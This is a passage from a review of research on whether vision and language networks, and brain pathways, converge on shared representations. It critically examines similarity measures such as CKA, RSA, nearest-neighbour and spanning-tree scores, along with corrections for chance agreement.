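The human brain represents a scene in more than one way. The ventral pathway, along the underside of the brain, is important for recognising objects. The dorsal pathway, along the top, helps guide actions, and the lateral pathway, on the side, processes motion and social information. Yet networks trained to recognise objects have seemed to match all three about equally well.

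Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, attribute this to the usual scores. RSA and linear prediction largely ignore rotations, so they can miss differences in what individual units respond to. To develop a score that would detect these differences, they used brain scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs, and broke the activity in each pathway into 20 non-negative components.

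The pathways had different components. Those in the ventral pathway responded to faces, places, bodies, text and food, while those in the lateral pathway responded to people interacting, hand actions and implied motion. Some in the dorsal pathway were harder to interpret. To compare a pathway with a network, Marvi and colleagues recorded whether each pair of photographs had the same strongest component in each. They averaged the results over 50 runs of the method and correlated the pathway's averages with the network's. By this measure, networks clearly matched the ventral pathway but matched the other two much less well.

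The result fits the idea that representations depend on what they are used for, since naming objects is closest to the work of the ventral pathway. It also makes it harder to say which human representation a universal one should match, because the same person has several. However, the photographs were still, so they may have revealed less of what a pathway that processes motion can do. Networks that learn to predict movement or control a body would provide a better test. The idea would gain support if these networks matched the dorsal or lateral pathway better and the ventral one worse.

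### Eyes that evolve for different tasks

The studies described so far changed how a network learned or compared existing networks. In 2025 Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues instead simulated the evolution of eyes. Their simulated agents had bodies, eyes and small neural networks, and over many generations the researchers selected those that performed best. Mutations could change the structure of the eyes, and the network that processed their signals evolved with them.

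In a simulation, agents that had to navigate a maze evolved simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye, while agents that had to tell objects apart evolved sharper, more camera-like eyes. When the simulation allowed new optical parts, lenses evolved as a way to collect more light without losing sharpness.

The simulations are good evidence that a difference in tasks can produce an adaptive difference in sensors. The agents lived under the same simulated physics, and selection favoured each kind of eye because it helped with the agent's own task. Shared ancestry or historical accident is a much less likely explanation here than it is for real animals. But the researchers chose the tasks and the range of possible eyes, so the simulations show what selection can do and cannot establish why insects or vertebrates have the eyes they have.

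The capped version of universality allows for agents with different eyes, but here the tasks determined which eyes evolved. To learn whether goals also shape how the networks process visual input, researchers could give both groups the same fixed eyes, evolve only their networks, and then test each network on the other group's task.

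## Whether larger models converge, and what similarity scores can show

In 2026 several research groups re-examined the rising agreement between vision and language networks that Huh and colleagues had reported. The groups studied many of the same networks but reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different kinds of agreement.

### How size inflates a score

A larger network can get a higher similarity score without becoming more like the network it is compared with. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to width and depth.

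Width is the number of units in a layer. If two networks have nothing in common, the products in the CKA formula are zero on average, but CKA squares them before adding them up, so accidental matches accumulate and do not cancel. With $d$ units in each network and $n$ stimuli, chance agreement is roughly $d/n$ when $d$ is small. If all the units are independent and equally variable, it is closer to

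$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 stimuli, this gives a chance level of 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. The responses of real units are correlated, which lowers these figures, but the chance level can still rise with width. For the nearest-neighbour score, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ and does not depend on network width.

Depth affects similarity scores because researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond. They usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows, so deeper networks tend to score higher even if their representations are no more alike.

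To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then search all the layers for the highest score again. They repeat this many times to find a threshold $c$ that chance rarely exceeds, usually no more than 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\; 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50.

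They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 image-caption pairs as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the networks seemed to be similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are.

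Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but not vice versa. They acknowledge that a low corrected score shows a lack of evidence for global convergence and cannot prove that there is none.

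Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a different explanation of the width effect. In their model, a network represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute, such as "red" or "edible". A wider network can make these directions more nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less and the distances between objects better reflect their shared attributes. Some of the increase in similarity with width would then be genuine. The model also explains how networks could agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Objects that share many attributes are close together in every network, but the distances can differ because each network can weight the attributes differently.

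Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers, agreed more about common words than rare ones. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more training, as a universalist would expect.

Shuffling corrects only for chance agreement. Networks with the same architecture may process the same sentence in similar ways even before training. That similarity disappears when the sentences no longer match, so the correction counts it as real. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score may therefore come more from a shared architecture than from a shared model of the world.

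### The same test with millions of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent of the items. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be other vehicles, because there is nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with the same 1,024 images and captions as queries, but searched for their neighbours among one million items and then among 15 million.

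Agreement between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in the largest one when measured with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so agreement is possible in a large collection. Two sensible choices can count as a disagreement. For example, the vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language network matches the car's caption with one about the same make.

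Agreement remained stable as the collection grew when neighbours were defined as the closest 1 per cent, which is 150,000 in a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but not fine detail. They think this also explains the result of Gröger and colleagues, whose "local" neighbourhoods covered the same 1 per cent and were therefore quite coarse.

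The relationship between a language model's ability and its agreement with the vision network also depended on the level of detail. Among one million items, stronger language models no longer agreed more with the vision network about an item's ten nearest neighbours, but they still agreed more about the nearest 1 per cent of items.

Koepke and colleagues then checked whether newer models had followed the original trend. They tested 55 language models against the same vision network and extended the line fitted to the models in the earlier study. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, agreement levelled off as the models improved, and the line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average did. The line did somewhat better when they measured ability by text prediction, where it explained 49 per cent of the variation, or by common sense, where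 it explained 30 per cent.

This counts against a steady rise towards full agreement, but the test improved only the language side. The levelling off also occurred with larger versions of the same vision network, but Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when both sides improve together, which is the case the Platonic hypothesis is about.

### Longer captions and overlapping Umwelten

A universalist can attribute imperfect agreement between vision and language models to the captions, because a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed descriptions improved agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested how far this improvement goes by generating captions of up to 500 words for photographs from a large categorized collection. They compared a vision network with 12 language models.

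Agreement improved up to about 100 to 250 words, but no further. The table shows it as a share of the agreement between vision networks, which serves as a realistic ceiling.

| Score | Vision-language agreement, share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each category | 77–85% |

CKA scores are much closer to their ceiling than RSA scores because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the photographs vary most. Three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The remaining directions contained more than noise, since networks of the same kind represented them similarly.

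Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language networks both represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently. They describe the two as overlapping Umwelten that share broad categories but arrange what is within them differently. The last row of the table fits this account less well, because agreement within categories was closer to its ceiling than agreement over all photographs. The gap to the ceiling therefore does not simply widen as the comparison becomes more detailed.

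The caption test is good evidence that missing words are not the whole explanation, but it can't rule out missing information. Some visual details may be impossible to put into words at any length, a limit Huh and colleagues accepted in the capped version of their hypothesis. The test also doesn't show that either arrangement is adaptive.

The formal argument for the Platonic hypothesis assumes that each picture has exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues also tested cases where this assumption fails, and found that agreement fell when they gave each image up to 11 captions or each caption up to 12 images. The drop is partly due to how the score is calculated. If one caption has several pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture of the same thing, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a different caption.

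### Shared links across the whole arrangement

Gröger and colleagues had compared local neighbours with global distances, so their two tests differed both in scale and in what they measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by testing whether the same items are linked, locally and globally, and then whether the lengths of the links agree.

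For the global comparison, they used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item without forming a loop. One builds it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. For $n$ items the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common:

$$s_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

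To bring in distance, they reduced the credit for a shared link according to how much its length differed between the two networks:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \ell_X - \log \ell_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\ell_X$ and $\ell_Y$ are the two lengths, adjusted for the overall size of each representation, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other gets a weight of 0.91 if $\tau$ is 1, but less than 0.0001 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

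Even after correction for chance, larger networks generally shared more neighbours and more tree links. Under stricter tests of distance, agreement weakened and rose less with network size, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related across the whole arrangement, but much less on the distances between them. The strictest tests require almost identical distances, so networks that fail them may still roughly agree on distance.

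### An order of strength

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask which kinds of agreement guarantee others. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists some of the criteria for perfect agreement, from strongest to weakest.

| What two networks must share | Score that tests it |
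|---|---|
| All distances, up to a change of scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with ranks |
| For each item, the order of all the others by distance | – |
| For each item, its $k$ nearest neighbours | Nearest-neighbour score |

Networks that rank all distances in the same order must have the same spanning tree, but networks can share neighbours without sharing a tree, or the reverse. In the formal argument by Huh and colleagues, networks agree on every distance, which is the strongest criterion. Their main evidence, however, came from comparing neighbours, which is one of the weakest criteria.

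Shi and colleagues also show that increasing the number of items while keeping ten neighbours makes the test compare networks at a finer scale, because the tenth neighbour gets closer. As they enlarged the collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs, agreement between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling. Agreement fell by about 14 per cent per doubling between pairs of vision networks, and by less than 1 per cent between copies of one language model trained from different starting weights.

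At least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found, from 0.135 to 0.008, therefore comes from measuring at a finer scale. The fine-scale disagreement is still real, and Koepke and colleagues had described their test in similar terms. But because the two scores measure agreement at different scales, the fall does not show that the original agreement was false.

Shi and colleagues' objection to the spanning-tree study is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of 136 pairs of vision and language networks, these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that two networks shared, so the tree score mostly measured nearest neighbours again. In nearly every pair, the networks also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this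 agreement increased with size. The spanning-tree study by You and colleagues therefore provides evidence of some shared global structure, but only weak evidence that networks converge on it as they grow.

### When the correction removes the trend

The case against global convergence is also uncertain, because correcting the highest score over all layers for chance can reverse a trend. Suppose a small network's best score is 0.50 and the highest chance level in any of its layers is 0.10, which gives a corrected score of about 0.44. A larger network has a best score of 0.55, but another, very wide layer has a chance level of 0.30. Its corrected score is about 0.36, so agreement seems to fall. If the best layer's own chance level is still 0.10, correcting that layer alone gives 0.50, so agreement seems to rise.

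Gröger and colleagues have good reason to correct for searching all the layers, since such a search can turn up a high score by chance. But the corrected maximum measures how far the best score exceeds what chance could produce anywhere in the network, not how well the best-matching layers agree.

Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 vision networks.

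| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction removed or reversed the trend in the model families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew faster than that chance level, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

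Their explanation is incomplete for LLaMA-1. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to remain if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 figures also come from only three model sizes, between 7 and 30 billion parameters, which are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

The neighbour trend can also reverse when the data are prepared differently. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing representations. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the network changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. A claim that models converge with scale should hold under several reasonable ways of preparing the data, and this one does not yet.

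### Differences that more data might not remove

The objective can keep two networks apart however much data they have. Shi and colleagues show this for two contrastive learners in a simplified world. One is the kind of learner in the formal argument by Huh and colleagues, and the other uses a different formula to separate genuine pairs from random ones. If the first learns a squared distance $D$ between two items, the second approaches

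$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a positive constant. This curve always rises, so the two learners agree on which pairs are closer, but it flattens, so large distances shrink relative to small ones. In simulations with eight test items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the complete order of distances after about 270 million examples, while 94 did after 17 billion. Their distances remained different even with far more data.

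This example supports both sides. More data produced agreement about order, as a universalist would expect, but the objective determined the distances, as the Umwelt hypothesis would predict. However, the distances in real vision and language networks differ by more than a curve that preserves order. Allowing for any such curve explained almost no more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

Architecture may also limit convergence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including mazes and a rope. The predictors had the same design, but each received its input from a different fixed vision network. Predictors whose vision networks were transformers, a design common in language models, generally became more alike during training. The one whose vision network used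 an older convolutional design remained different from the others.

Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the convolutional version was also less capable, succeeding in 26 per cent of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 68 to 90 per cent for the others. Huh and colleagues expect only capable networks to converge, so the test would be more informative if the convolutional version performed as well as the rest.

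### Similar distances from different features

Correcting for chance doesn't show why two systems agree. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that responds only to how shiny an object is and another that responds only to its shape. Given balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems may put the balloons near the bulbs and far from the dogs. RSA would then give them a high similarity score even though they respond to different features.

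They tested this by adding a single pixel to each training picture, in a position that revealed the picture's category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that an ordinary network represented as similar. The network trained on these pictures learned to rely entirely on the pixel and could not recognise pictures without it. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and an ordinary one was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels did not match those between categories.

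The same method worked with brain data. Networks that relied on a small patch in each picture matched the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as well as ordinary networks did. For the human comparison, Dujmović and colleagues arranged the pixels by category instead of copying distances from brain recordings. They placed the pixels for living things near one another and those for objects elsewhere, with smaller groups for faces and bodies. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as one trained on ordinary pictures.

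The comparison with humans matters most because different natural features often follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, texture and colour more than either resembles a ship, so a system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture could produce similar distances. However, the researchers created the misleading pixels themselves, and they acknowledge that their results do not show that such features explain published similarities between brains and networks.

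Landau and Keren object that similarity scores do not establish what a network represents. To find out which feature a system responds to, researchers can use stimuli in which the features vary separately, such as shiny dogs and dull light bulbs. If two systems respond to different features, their agreement should fall on these stimuli.

### Small differences in brain data

Brain experiments usually use few stimuli, so chance agreement can be very high. With 118 pictures and 500 independent, equally variable neurons in each of two animals, the earlier formula gives a chance CKA of 0.81. Ten neighbours would also make up more than 8 per cent of the pictures, so the neighbour score would be coarser than the one Koepke and colleagues criticised.

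CKA is the score most likely to miss a difference along a direction with little variance. Suppose that two animals both separate living things from objects along one strong direction. Each also has a weaker direction with a tenth of the variance, and these weaker directions are unrelated. One might track the ripeness of fruit and the other the texture of bark. Their CKA is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.99$$

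A fruit-eating animal might depend on the weaker direction. RSA can also miss this kind of difference, as in the earlier example of the four objects.

The neighbour score is more sensitive to such a difference if the stimuli include many kinds of fruit and $k$ is small. But it ignores distance, which determines whether an animal can tell two things apart when its neurons are noisy. For example, one animal might represent unripe fruit, ripe fruit and a leaf at 0, 0.9 and 2 along a line, and another at 0, 0.1 and 1. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both animals, the spanning trees are identical, and the distances have the same order. The neighbour, tree and rank-based RSA scores are therefore all 1, while CKA is 0.87.

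If each response varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the first animal could tell ripe from unripe fruit correctly about 93 per cent of the time from a single response. The second would be right only about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. To detect this difference, researchers would have to measure the distance between ripe and unripe fruit relative to the noise in each animal:

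$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{\text{ripe}} - \mu_{\text{unripe}}|}{\sigma}$$

Here the two values of $\mu$ are the average responses and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This gives a $d'$ of 3 for the first animal and 0.33 for the second. Researchers could then test whether animals with a larger $d'$ choose ripe fruit more often, and whether reducing $d'$ makes their choices worse.
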